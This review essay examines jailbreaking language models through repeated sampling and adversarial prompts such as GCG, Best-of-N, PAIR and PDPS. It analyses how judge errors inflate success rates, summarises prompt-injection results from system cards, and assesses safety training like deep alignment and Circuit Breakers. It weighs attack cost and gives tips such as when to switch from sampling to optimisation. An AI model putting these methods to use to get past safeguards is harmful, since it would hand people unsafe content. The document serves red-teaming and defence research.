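The entropy objective works fastest on Llama 3.1 8B. After five steps, the agreement objective had not improved on 50 plain draws, while the entropy objective was 18 points ahead. After 250 steps, the two were five points apart, a gap that means little because the same paper reports both 79% and 65% for GCG with 50 draws on this model. With a single draw, the agreement objective was better, at 37% against 29%. Beyer and colleagues suggest starting with entropy and switching to agreement later.

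They also compare the 84% with plain sampling, which reached 46% with 50 draws and only 65% with 1,000. This comparison gives both attacks the same number of draws but leaves out the compute used to optimize the prompt. Each step takes as much compute as 92 answers, so 250 steps take as much as 23,000. Nobody drew that many answers from the unaltered request, but extending the trend between the measured points gives an ASR between about 76% and 84%, depending on which of the paper's figures we start from. Such extrapolations are unreliable, and Biroli argues that the curve for Best-of-N steepens as attempts accumulate, in which case a straight extension would be too low. The entropy objective may therefore have little or no advantage over plain sampling when both use the same total compute.

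The five-step version compares better with plain sampling. It reached 64% using about as much compute as 510 answers, half of what plain sampling needed to reach 65%. An attacker who has to read or grade the results also has 50 answers to check instead of 1,000.

The objective failed on the model with Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains the model to disrupt its internal representations when it starts to produce harmful content. Even after 250 steps, 50 draws succeeded on only 7% of requests. The agreement objective did little better, and 1,000 plain draws reached 9% to 13%. This is plausibly because the defence doesn't depend on how the answer begins, so a wider choice of openings barely helps the attacker.

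The Llama 2 model with extra safety training should also have been difficult to attack, because its developers had trained it to return to a refusal after a partly compliant opening. Beyer and colleagues conjecture that this training covered only one kind of opening and that the entropy objective led to others. But the agreement objective did almost as well on the same model, so the variety of openings can't fully explain the result.

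### When the unsafe answers lie too deep

Sampling can be combined with adversarial prompting. On Qwen3-32B, even 1,024 independent answers succeeded on only 56% of the AdvBench requests. Hajra and colleagues then added the same short phrase to the end of every request. The phrase was already known to encourage an agreeing answer, and they didn't optimise it.

| Decoding method | Request alone | With the added phrase |
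|---|---|---|
| Greedy, 1 answer | not reported | 64% |
| Independent sampling, 64 answers | 15% | 99% |
| PDPS, 64 answers | 43% | 100% |
| Independent sampling, 1,024 answers | 56% | not reported |

Combining the phrase with 64 sampled answers worked far better than using the phrase with one greedy answer or sampling 64 answers without it. With the phrase, at least 35 requests got a harmless greedy answer but a harmful one among 64 samples. For these requests, the phrase must have made compliance likely enough to show up in sampling without making it the most probable outcome.

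On the bare request, PDPS nearly tripled the success rate of independent sampling with the same number of finished answers. With the phrase, it added only one point, because a careful search helps little when unsafe answers are already common.

The result comes from one model, one test set and one phrase, and a developer could train a model to resist a phrase this well known. But it shows that testing with plain sampling alone can make a model look much safer than it is under a trivial change of prompt. Testing only the phrase with greedy decoding would also have missed more than a third of the failures.

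### Taking the target from the model's own answers

Sampling can also guide the optimisation of an adversarial suffix. GCG and similar attacks usually train the suffix towards a fixed opening that agrees to the request, which a safety-trained model would almost never write. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead takes its targets from the model's own answers. The program samples a varied batch of answers at a high temperature, picks one that is harmful and relevant to the request, and adjusts the suffix to make that answer more probable. It then samples a new batch with the new suffix and repeats. Because the model has just written each target, the suffix doesn't have to raise the target's probability as much as it would for a fixed opening.

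The new attack had an average success rate of 98.8% on 100 AdvBench requests across four open models, with a limit of 300 optimisation steps. The best competing method, a refined version of GCG, averaged 53.2%. In a timing test on Llama 3 8B, the new attack took 3.7 hours for the whole set, while GCG took 16.1 hours.

The size of the gap is hard to interpret. The limit of 300 steps didn't count the answers drawn to find targets, at least 30 per round. The attack also adapts the suffix length and the search schedule, so the gap isn't due to the varied targets alone. And the judge uses the same five qualities that the program uses to pick targets, which favours this attack over the others.

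The scoring rule is also flawed, because it can count a harmless answer as a successful jailbreak. Harmfulness contributes 40% of the score, and relevance, usefulness, coherence and the absence of a refusal contribute 15% each. An answer passes at 0.6, so a completely harmless answer with full marks on the other four qualities passes. Such answers may be rare, but one with a harm score of only 0.3 and 0.8 on everything else also passes.

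Xiu and colleagues also report a 100% success rate on 40 models, but they set no limit on the number of rounds, and one request took 926. The attack needs the model's weights, so we can infer little from it about closed services. More generally, an answer from the unsafe tail can help an attacker even if it isn't good enough by itself, because it gives the optimiser a direction to search in.

### When each approach pays off

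How deep the unsafe answers lie matters most. Plain sampling needs $1/\rho$ draws on average to find the first unsafe answer. If optimising the prompt costs as much as $C$ answers and raises the probability to $\rho'$, the average total is $C + 1/\rho'$. Optimisation therefore pays only if

$$C < \frac{1}{\rho} - \frac{1}{\rho'}.$$

The table is based on the compute GCG needs on Llama 3.1 8B and on two illustrative assumptions: five steps make unsafe answers ten times as likely, and 250 steps make half of the answers unsafe.

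| Chance per plain draw | No optimisation | 5 steps | 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 470 | about 23,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 560 | about 23,000 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1,460 | about 23,000 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 10,460 | about 23,000 |

If a request has a $\rho$ of 1%, plain sampling will usually succeed before five GCG steps are finished, so there is no reason to run them, however good the resulting prompt would be. Long optimisation makes sense only when unsafe answers are extremely rare. An attacker doesn't know $\rho$ in advance, but after about 300 draws without a success it is probably below 1%, and it would be reasonable to start changing the prompt. Beyer and colleagues propose future attacks that make this decision automatically for each request.

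The calculation changes if one prompt works for many requests, since the attacker has to find it only once. The phrase used on Qwen3-32B is the extreme case, with a $C$ of practically zero for every request.

The comparison also changes when the target's owner can limit or flag repeated requests, as He and colleagues point out. An attack that needs 1,000 attempts may then be blocked or detected before it succeeds. An attack such as ReNeLLM has the advantage in this case because it does most of its work away from the target and sends it only four prompts. Repeated sampling is most attractive on a downloaded model, where nobody counts the calls.

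The choice of attack also depends largely on the attacker's access to the model. GCG and the Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack require the model's weights. The entropy objective needs only the first token's logits, which some interfaces provide, though Beyer and colleagues tested it only with full access. Someone limited to a chat window can still combine adversarial prompting with repeated sampling by reusing a prompt that worked on another model and asking several times. Even a prompt that transfers poorly may be good enough if it raises the chance of the desired answer from one in a million to one in a hundred.

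## How far can the reported success rates be trusted?

Every comparison of attacks so far has assumed that every counted success is real. But when an attacker keeps the best of $N$ answers, one mistake by the judge is enough for a failed request to be counted as a success, and the chance of such a mistake grows with $N$.

### Small errors and many draws

Suppose a judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of safe answers, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it flags at least one of $N$ safe answers is then $1-(1-f)^N$, the same formula as for finding a real unsafe answer, with $f$ in place of $\rho$. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers would count 63% of requests as broken after 100 draws, even if every answer was safe. Nguyen and colleagues calculate 39.5% for the same error rate at 50 draws. At 1,000 draws, an error rate of 0.1% is enough to reach 63%.

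In practice, a judge's mistakes are correlated. A judge that recognises a standard refusal will usually recognise 99 near-copies of it too, so it is likely to make few mistakes when a model refuses in uniform language. Varied answers give it more chances to make a mistake, so high temperatures and methods such as PDPS could produce more false successes along with the real ones.

A judge's errors also matter more when harmful answers are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. If 100 of 100,000 answers are harmful, it flags 90 harmful answers and 999 safe ones, so only about 8% of its flags are correct. If a strong jailbreak made half the answers harmful, about 99% of its flags would be correct.

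Judge errors cast some doubt on the far end of the coverage curves. Hajra and colleagues found that the ASR for Llama-2-7B on AdvBench rose from 18% at 64 draws to 73% at 1,024. Requests with a $\rho$ of around one in a thousand would explain the rise, but so would a judge that wrongly flags about 0.12% of safe answers. The early part of a curve is more reliable. A false-positive rate of 0.4% alone could produce the 98% ASR that Qwen2.5-7B reached at 1,024 draws, but it would produce only about 6% at 16 draws, where the measured ASR was already 49%.

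Missed harmful answers are less of a problem. If a judge misses half of them at random, the apparent $\rho$ halves, and doubling the number of draws compensates. But more draws won't help if the judge never recognises a particular kind of harm.

### One set of answers, several success rates

Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2-7B shows how much results can vary between judges. Their Qwen3 judge flagged a harmful answer to 50% of the unaltered requests in 100 draws. They also scored answers in two other ways. Keyword matching checked only that an answer contained no refusal phrases. A fine-tuned classifier, trained on pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, scored answers for risk.

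| Scoring method | ASR, 1 draw | ASR, 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3 judge | 0% | 50% |
| Informal manual check | not reported | about 42% |

With one draw, all three automatic methods agreed perfectly, so validating keyword matching on single answers from this model would have revealed no problem. After 100 draws, keyword matching had found at least one answer without a refusal phrase for every request, but some of the answers the researchers inspected were incoherent text containing words from the request.

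The 42% comes from one person's subjective judgement, so it can't settle which method is right, though that person largely agreed with the Qwen3 judge on the cases it had flagged. It is unclear from the paper whether the Qwen3 judge scored all 100 answers to each request or only one selected by another model. If it scored only one, 50% may be too low. The experiment still supports the main claim about repeated sampling, since even the lowest estimate is far above zero.

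The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking of attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models, including one that translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Keyword matching ranked translation first, with a success rate of 96.0%, and the Qwen3 judge ranked it last, with 2.7%. Of the 50 Vicuna-7B answers they read, 31 just translated the request back into English. The classifier and the Qwen3 judge differed in more than strictness. The classifier gave translation a higher rate than the Qwen3 judge did, at 62.7%, but gave DeepInception, which uses nested science fiction stories, a lower one, at 0% compared with 37.3%.

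Beyer and colleagues checked their judge, StrongREJECT, more formally. It was designed to raise few false alarms, and they asked two people to grade 400 answers it had flagged. The graders agreed with 59% of the flags on single greedy answers and 54% of the flags in runs where the judge had flagged only one of many sampled answers.

Beyer and colleagues used this to calculate corrected success rates. For GCG on Llama 3.1 8B, the correction lowers the success rate from 32% to 25% with one draw and from 65% to 62% with 50. They say they multiply the success rate by the judge's precision, but the one-draw result doesn't match that method. Multiplying 32% by 59% gives 19%, and the corrected rate they report would require a precision of about 79%.

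The 50-draw correction is small because most broken requests had several flagged answers, and at least one of them is probably harmful. But this assumes that the judge's mistakes on different answers to the same request are independent. If the judge makes the same mistake on every answer to a request, extra flags add no evidence. In the worst case, only 54% of the requests counted as broken would actually be broken, and the ASR would fall to 35%. Sampling would still look much better than a single answer, because the one-draw ASR would fall to 19%.

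False alarms can also make an attack look weaker. Best-of-N jailbreaking stops as soon as the judge flags an answer. If a person later rejects that answer, the request counts as a failure, although further attempts might have succeeded. The curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flatten at high $N$, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to this problem. To reduce these early stops, they ignored answers of 50 words or fewer, answers that mostly repeated the request, and answers with phrases typical of a model trying to decode scrambled text.

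### Asking the same judge ten times

A language model used as a judge can give different verdicts on the same answer. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured how much this matters for four attacks: Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, which leads up to the harmful request over several turns of conversation. They tested five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and used two sizes of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, as judges.

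Their metric, Consistency for Attack Success, counts a jailbreak only if all of $k$ verdicts are harmful:

$$\text{CAS}(k) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} r_j,$$

where $r_j$ is 1 for a harmful verdict and 0 for a safe one. The product is 0 as soon as one verdict is safe. The ASR is then the share of prompts for which the product equals 1.

Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. PAIR's rate fell from 96% to 80%, and the largest drop was for Best-of-N on Llama 3.1 70B. PAIR still ranked ahead of TAP, and TAP ahead of Best-of-N.

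Monteuuis and colleagues treat the drop as the amount by which the usual single verdict inflates success. Inflation probably explains part of it, because an attack that searches until the judge returns a "harmful" verdict tends to stop on answers that received that verdict by chance. The judge is then less likely to return the same verdict a second time. Requiring ten harmful verdicts during the search as well as in the test raised the ASR under that test by 12 to 30 points, which fits this explanation.

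Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row is strict. If each verdict independently has a 90% chance of flagging a truly harmful answer, all ten will flag it only 35% of the time. The true success rate could therefore lie anywhere between the two figures, or outside them, and finding it would require human labels.

The judge's temperature had the largest effect. At 0, requiring ten verdicts made no difference because the judge gave the same verdict each time. At 1.0, the ten-verdict ASR was 15 to 54 points lower, with Crescendo falling from 86% to 32%. The paper's introduction describes the same 54 points as an inflation of the single-verdict rate, which contradicts the detailed results. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 is an easy way to make a study repeatable, but the repeated verdict can still be wrong.

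Changing the target model's temperature changed the ASR by up to 18 points, but in no consistent direction. Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that researchers needn't report the temperature, but the evidence is too thin to support that advice. They describe using only ten prompts, although an appendix calculates confidence intervals as if there were 1,000. Ten prompts with five runs each would give 50 results, and an ASR near 50% would then be uncertain by about 14 points in either direction. The uncertainty could be larger because runs of the same prompt resemble one another. The experiment could therefore easily miss an effect of ten points. It also doesn't cover plain resampling, where temperature mattered more as the number of draws grew.

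### Once, or on demand?

Monteuuis and colleagues were partly motivated by a jailbreak that had a published attack success rate of 80% but worked on only five of ten attempts. A single success rate can't show both whether an attacker can obtain an unsafe answer at all and whether they can obtain one on demand.

If each draw independently succeeds with probability $p$, all $k$ draws succeed with probability $p^k$. For a prompt with a $p$ of 10%, ten draws have a 65% chance of producing at least one success, but only a one in ten billion chance of producing ten.

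The chance of at least one success is the relevant figure when a single answer is enough to do the damage. Someone who wants working instructions for a weapon, for example, only needs to get them once. The chance that each draw succeeds, $p$, matters more when the harm depends on volume. A fraudster who wants 10,000 different messages needs about a million draws if $p$ is 1% but only about 20,000 if it is 50%. It also matters to anyone who sells or shares a jailbreak, and to an attacker who gets only one attempt or can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

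The ten-verdict results don't measure reliability in this sense, because the judge must have been scoring the same answers each time. If the target had written a new answer for each verdict, the verdicts would have varied even with the judge at temperature 0, and they didn't vary.

To test reliability, Hughes and colleagues took altered prompts that had worked once in a Best-of-N attack and sent each one 100 more times. The table gives the share of the new answers that were harmful.

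| Temperature | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.0% | 44.7% | 15.5% | 14.9% | 24.3% | 26.4% | 28.6% |
| 0 | 51.7% | 50.3% | 23.4% | 15.0% | 27.6% | 28.7% | 32.8% |

The averages here are calculated from the table's rows. The paper's caption instead gives 32% at temperature 1 and 47% at temperature 0. Its main text gives 30% for temperature 1, and its introduction gives about 20%. The rows support roughly 30% at temperature 1. They also show that lowering the temperature to 0 improves reliability by about four points, not the 15 implied by the caption. At temperature 1, the paper reports 25% for images and 15% for audio.

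At temperature 0, most prompts worked either nearly every time or almost never, which the averages don't show. This is expected when a model repeats its most probable answer, but commercial services don't always repeat their answers exactly. When Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each at temperature 0, the exact-match rate between answers was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

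Hughes and colleagues conclude that Best-of-N exploits randomness rather than finding reliable jailbreaks. The prompts it finds are indeed unreliable, but they work far more often than the plain request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the unaltered requests when asked once, compared with 46% for prompts that had already worked. Part of this gap exists because the second figure leaves out requests that never yielded a harmful answer. Even so, a prompt that works 46% of the time will succeed at least once in five tries about 95% of the time, which is reliable enough for many purposes.

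### When one draw ranks models wrongly

Developers and customers often use success rates to compare models, but the number of sampled responses can change their ranking. Beyer and colleagues found this with Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Attack | Gemma, 1 draw | Llama, 1 draw | Gemma, 50 draws | Llama, 50 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 25% | 32% | 73% | 65% |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 37% | 37% | 84% | 68% |
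| AutoDAN | 61% | 71% | 96% | 96% |
| PAIR | 18% | 12% | 44% | 36% |
| BEAST | 9% | 21% | 27% | 52% |

Under GCG, Gemma looks safer than Llama with one sampled response and less safe with 50. Beyer and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's rare but severe answers. Gemma probably has a modest chance $\rho$ of giving an unsafe answer on many requests, while Llama's unsafe answers are concentrated on fewer requests with a higher $\rho$.

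With 100 requests, gaps of seven or eight points could be chance. But another set of GCG figures in the same paper shows the same reversal. The success rate is lower for Gemma than for Llama with one draw (20% against 37%) and higher with 50 (87% against 79%). Under REINFORCE-GCG, two models that tie with one draw are 16 points apart with more draws. The reversal also remains after the correction for judge errors, with Gemma five points lower at one draw and eight points higher at 50.

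Which of the two models is safer depends on the attack. Gemma remained safer than Llama under BEAST and when the researchers sent the unaltered requests, even with 1,000 draws, but it was less safe under PAIR at both numbers of draws. Anyone who says one model is safer than another therefore needs to specify the attack as well as the number of draws.

### What developers publish

Some developers now report success over repeated attempts, but the available figures are mostly for prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads during a task, such as a web page, to make it do something its user didn't ask for. The attacker isn't resampling answers to a harmful request, so these figures don't measure $\rho$. They do show how much a single-attempt rate can understate success over repeated attempts.

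The figures come from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its Claude models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports results for Opus 4.6, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a later comparison.

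| Model | Test | 1 attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% | 0% at 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Indirect injection | 0.5% | 5.5% at 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect injection | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Indirect injection | not quoted | 16.5% at 15 |
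| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Indirect injection | not quoted | 20.0% at 15 |

With added safeguards, the success rate against Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface was 57.1% after 200 attempts. The same model's rate in coding was zero, which shows how much the setting matters. The tests differ between system cards, so the fall from 63% for Opus 4.5 to 2.0% for Opus 5 doesn't measure progress, but the comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 uses the same test.

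Repeated attempts helped attackers less than the single-attempt rates suggest. If every attack on Opus 4.5 had the same 4.7% chance of success on each attempt, 99% would succeed within 100 attempts. The reported figure was 63%, probably because some cases are much harder than others, as with harmful requests. Extrapolating from the single-attempt rate would have overstated the risk, but reporting only that rate would have hidden most of it.

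The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser-agent scenarios. If these were a random sample of possible scenarios, the true share of vulnerable ones could be as high as 2.3%. Attackers could succeed more often than that because they don't choose scenarios at random.

VentureBeat compared safety documents available after the release of Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and found that only Anthropic reported prompt injection results over repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google and Meta gave no multi-attempt results. Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in the result, chose to publish the figures for Muse Spark and GPT-5.6 Sol in its own card.

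### What a sound report states

Per-draw success and coverage at several values of $N$ are both essential. Researchers can calculate the whole coverage curve from stored answers with the estimator for random batches. Publishing the number of harmful answers for each request would let others recalculate both measures and see whether a few requests account for most of the successes.

Researchers also have to report the sampling settings (including temperature, top-p and any other cutoff), the system prompt and the maximum answer length. Monteuuis and colleagues add the judge's temperature, the number of harmful verdicts required at each stage, and confidence intervals. Nguyen and colleagues ask for a matched baseline. If an attack gets five answers per request, researchers should also send the unaltered request five times, because otherwise nobody can tell what the attack added. Nguyen and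 colleagues also recommend a final judge that was not used to guide the attack.

Readers also need to know what the judge counts as harmful. Hughes and colleagues accepted any relevant harmful information, however incomplete, while other studies set a threshold on a severity score. It also helps to check that the sampled responses are distinct, since repeated copies of one answer don't test the model's less likely responses.

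The judge's error rate is the hardest figure to provide. If all 1,000 answers sampled for a request are safe, the judge can still report a false success by wrongly flagging one of them. To keep this below 5% of such requests, the judge can wrongly flag at most about 0.005% of safe answers, assuming its errors are independent. Demonstrating such a low rate with 95% confidence would take nearly 60,000 human-labelled safe answers without a single false alarm.

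Reading only the answers the judge flagged takes much less work than reading them all. For each request, a person reads flagged answers until they find a harmful one, and the request counts as broken only if they do. If the reader makes no mistakes and the attack keeps sampling after the first flag, the judge's false alarms no longer affect coverage. To estimate how many harmful answers the judge missed, people also have to read a random sample of the answers it didn't flag.

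## Can safety training remove unsafe answers rather than make them rare?

Repeated sampling works only if $\rho$, the chance that a single answer is unsafe, is large enough for the attacker to find an unsafe answer within their budget. Training that lowered $\rho$ to one in a billion would stop the attack without making $\rho$ exactly zero, but ordinary refusal training often leaves it much higher.

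### Why rare answers survive training

In reinforcement learning, the developer scores answers that the model has written. If safe answers earn a reward of 1 and unsafe ones 0, the average reward is $1-\rho$, so reducing $\rho$ from 1% to one in a billion raises the average by only 0.01. The training signal also weakens as $\rho$ falls. If $\rho$ is a logistic function of an adjustable parameter, the average reward changes with that parameter at a rate of $\rho(1-\rho)$, which is about 25 times smaller at a $\rho$ of 1% than at 50%. And at a $\rho$ of 0.1%, a batch of 16 answers has only a 1.6% chance of containing an unsafe answer to penalise.

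Developers usually also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, which protects its other abilities. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, build on the known solution to this problem:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to request $x$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The ideal result only reweights the starting model's answers, so any answer that was possible before remains possible. If safe answers score $\Delta$ more than unsafe ones, training divides the odds of an unsafe answer by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. For a model that starts out unsafe 70% of the time, a $\Delta/\beta$ of 7 leaves a $\rho$ of 0.21%, and an attacker with 1,024 draws succeeds 89% of the time. A $\Delta/\beta$ of 14 leaves a $\rho$ of about two in a million,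 and the same attacker succeeds 0.2% of the time. Training can therefore, in principle, make unsafe answers too rare to exploit, but in practice it has to do so using samples that hardly ever contain them.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found that refusal training mostly changes how answers begin. They compared the probabilities that safety-trained Llama and Gemma models and their base versions gave to each token of harmful answers. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. Even a base model can look safe if its answer starts with a refusal. When the researchers started the Llama-2-7B base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

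A model can therefore earn a high reward just by making refusal openings more likely. The example conversations don't correct this, because people rarely write an answer that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. Reinforcement learning doesn't correct it either, because a model that nearly always opens with a refusal is rarely penalised for what it would have written after a different opening. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer, the trained models' attack success rate (ASR) rose from near zero to over 50%. They count random sampling among the attacks that exploit this weakness, because it can produce a harmful opening by chance.

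They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, which raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. That few examples could hardly have taught the model how to answer 330 varied test requests, so most of that knowledge must have remained after safety training.

### Training on the model's own rare failures

Developers can search for unsafe answers when training rarely encounters them. Hajra and colleagues collected unsafe answers with independent sampling, diverse beam search, and PDPS, which completes only a varied few of many partial answers. Each method drew 64 answers per request. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the same model on each collection, using the unsafe answers as negative examples and the model's own refusals as positive ones. They trained each copy for 25 passes through the data with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that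 scores answers relative to others for the same request. They tested every copy with 64 independent draws.

| Source of the unsafe examples | Final ASR, 64 draws | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 75% | – |
| Diverse beam search | 41% | 34 points |
| Independent sampling | 36% | 39 points |
| PDPS | 24% | 51 points |

According to the abstract, PDPS gives "33% and 41% greater reductions" than independent sampling and diverse beam search. Those percentages show how much lower the final ASR is. The reductions are 31% and 50% greater.

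The PDPS copy did best even though the test used independent sampling, which had supplied another copy's training examples. Hajra and colleagues credit the variety of the failures PDPS finds, but PDPS also finds more of them. The paper doesn't name the model or test set for this experiment. The starting ASR matches Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, the pair used in most of its side experiments, where PDPS found unsafe answers to 97% of requests and independent sampling to 75%. If this experiment used the same pair, the copy trained on independent samples may have had no negative examples for a quarter of the requests. Diverse beam search provides some evidence that variety matters, because it found unsafe answers to 88% of requests, but the answers were less varied and training on them produced the weakest hardening. However, its five-point gap to independent sampling could easily be chance, and even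 the 12-point gap between PDPS and independent sampling is only borderline significant if the test had 100 requests, as in the main experiments.

A larger problem is that the paper describes no separation between training and test requests. If they were the same, the model may have memorised which requests to refuse, and the ASR on new requests could be much higher. The researchers also didn't measure how often the hardened models refused harmless requests. A model that refuses everything has an ASR of 0%, and the training as described includes no helpful answers to harmless requests.

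We can also infer little about more persistent attackers from an ASR of 24% at 64 draws. If every request had the same $\rho$, it would be about 0.4%, and the ASR at 1,024 draws would be 99%. If the remaining failures all came from a few very vulnerable requests, the ASR would stay at 24%. Hajra and colleagues didn't test the hardened copies with more draws, PDPS or an adversarial prompt. The experiment is therefore evidence that training on varied failures made one model more resistant to 64 plain draws, but not that the tail has gone. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, argue for variety in prompts too, since protecting against many kinds of attack requires finding many kinds of attack prompt.

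### Recovering after a bad opening

Qi and colleagues proposed a different remedy, called deep safety alignment. They trained a model on conversations in which the answer starts harmful and then turns into a refusal. After this training, the model can still refuse when it happens to sample a harmful opening.

Even a modest chance of stopping at each sentence can compound over a long answer. If a model has a 10% chance of stopping at each sentence after a harmful opening, only 12% of harmful answers would reach 20 sentences. With a 30% chance, fewer than one in a thousand would. In the earlier approximation of $\rho$, refusal training mainly lowers the chance of getting past the opening, while recovery training lowers the hazard, the chance that an answer is harmful once it is past the opening.

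Beyer and colleagues tested a deeply aligned Llama 2 7B model under repeated sampling. With unaltered requests, its ASR was at most 1% with one draw, 4% to 5% with 100, and 9% with 1,000. Hajra and colleagues had measured 97% on HarmBench for ordinary Llama-2-7B with 1,024 draws. They used a different judge and selection of requests, as well as a random suffix, but a gap this wide suggests that recovery training reduced $\rho$ considerably.

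Adversarial prompts undid much of that protection. The table gives the ASR of the deeply aligned model and of a Llama 3 8B model defended with Circuit Breakers, which disrupt the model's internal representations of harmful output.

| Attack | Deep alignment, 1 draw | Deep alignment, 50 draws | Circuit Breakers, 1 draw | Circuit Breakers, 50 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, agreement objective | 4% | 52% | 2% | 11% |
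| GCG, entropy objective | 1% | 55% | 1% | 7% |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 12% | 54% | 4% | 13% |
| PAIR | 2% | 12% | 1% | 5% |
| AutoDAN | 1% | 4% | 1% | 8% |
| BEAST | 0% | 4% | 1% | 3% |

A developer who drew one answer per request under GCG would have seen an ASR of at most 4% for deep alignment and might have considered the problem solved. The single-draw figures are also noisy. An average $\rho$ of 1% can't produce an expected ASR above 40% with 50 draws, so the 1% for the entropy objective was probably low by chance. Another set of GCG runs in the same paper gave 6% with one draw and 37% with 50. The 50-draw figure is lower there, but it leads to the same conclusion.

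Beyer and colleagues conjecture that the recovery training covered too few kinds of bad opening. Their reason is that the training examples came from a version of the original model that had been fine-tuned to comply, so the deeply aligned model may have learned to recover only from openings of that kind. They didn't test this by training on a wider range of openings and repeating the attack.

Later work tries to make recovery more general. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) follows the request with a random number of tokens from a known harmful answer and trains the model to refuse from there. It also penalises the harmful text directly, to make it less probable even when the model fails to refuse. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the problem to token-by-token learning, which concentrates the training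 signal on early tokens and leaves later ones almost unchanged. It completes the training at those later positions and reports reductions of 96% to 98% in attack success. Such a reduction helps, but it may not be enough against repeated sampling. If $\rho$ fell from 10% to 0.3%, an attacker with 1,024 draws would still succeed 95% of the time.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that depth alone is the wrong goal. Inserting harmful text at a random point could still turn an answer harmful after it had begun with a refusal, because models tend to continue whatever they have just written. The paper therefore proposes training the model to recover from harmful text inserted anywhere in its answer, using the most damaging insertions. An attacker who can only resample can't insert text, but the training could still help if the model drifts into harmful content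 partway through an answer.

### Breaking the harmful answer from inside

Circuit Breakers reroutes the representations that accompany harmful output, so the answer breaks down wherever the harmful content begins. Repeated sampling should therefore help the attacker less than it does against ordinary refusal training.

Beyer and colleagues' results fit this expectation. With unaltered requests, the ASR was 1% with one draw, 3% to 4% with 100, and 9% to 13% with 1,000, depending on the temperature. None of the five attacks in their main comparison exceeded 13% with 50 draws. The true rates may be lower, because the judge may have flagged safe answers. If only 54% of its flags were correct, as in the borderline cases that people checked, 9% to 13% would fall to about 5% to 7%. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.014% of safe answers could by itself produce the 13% at 1,000 draws. The rates at 1,000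 draws are therefore weak evidence that a tail of unsafe answers remains, though they also fall far short of proving that there is none.

The stronger evidence against complete removal comes from attackers with access to the weights. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) attacked a model trained with Circuit Breakers by adjusting the vectors that represent input tokens, without requiring the results to match real words. They conclude that the original claims of robustness to such attacks may be overestimated. They caution that the finding may not carry over to more realistic attacks, and users can't send arbitrary vectors through a chat window. But it suggests that Circuit Breakers makes harmful answers harder to get by the usual methods without erasing the underlying knowledge from the model.

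### Training for the worst answer instead of the average

Another approach changes what training optimises. An attacker who resamples picks the worst of $N$ answers, so Balashankar and colleagues train the model to improve that worst answer. They first rank each answer by $u$, the share of the starting model's answers to the same request that it beats. Training then uses the reward

$$\Phi(u) = -e^{-10u}.$$

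The worst possible answer gets a score of −1, an answer at the tenth percentile gets −0.37, and a median answer gets −0.007. Improving a median answer therefore barely raises its score, so nearly all the training pressure is on the worst answers.

The test used a PaLM 2 model and conversations from Anthropic's harmlessness data. It compared the worst of four answers from the trained model with the worst of four from the starting model, and counted how often the trained model's was better. The win rate was up to 5% higher than for the best competing training method. This win rate isn't an ASR, since an answer can be better than a terrible one and still be unsafe. The automatic judge agreed with human preferences only 77% of the time, and results from four draws may not hold for 1,000. The ranking relied on 100 stored answers per request, which is too few to distinguish an answer in the worst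 1% from one in the worst 0.01%.

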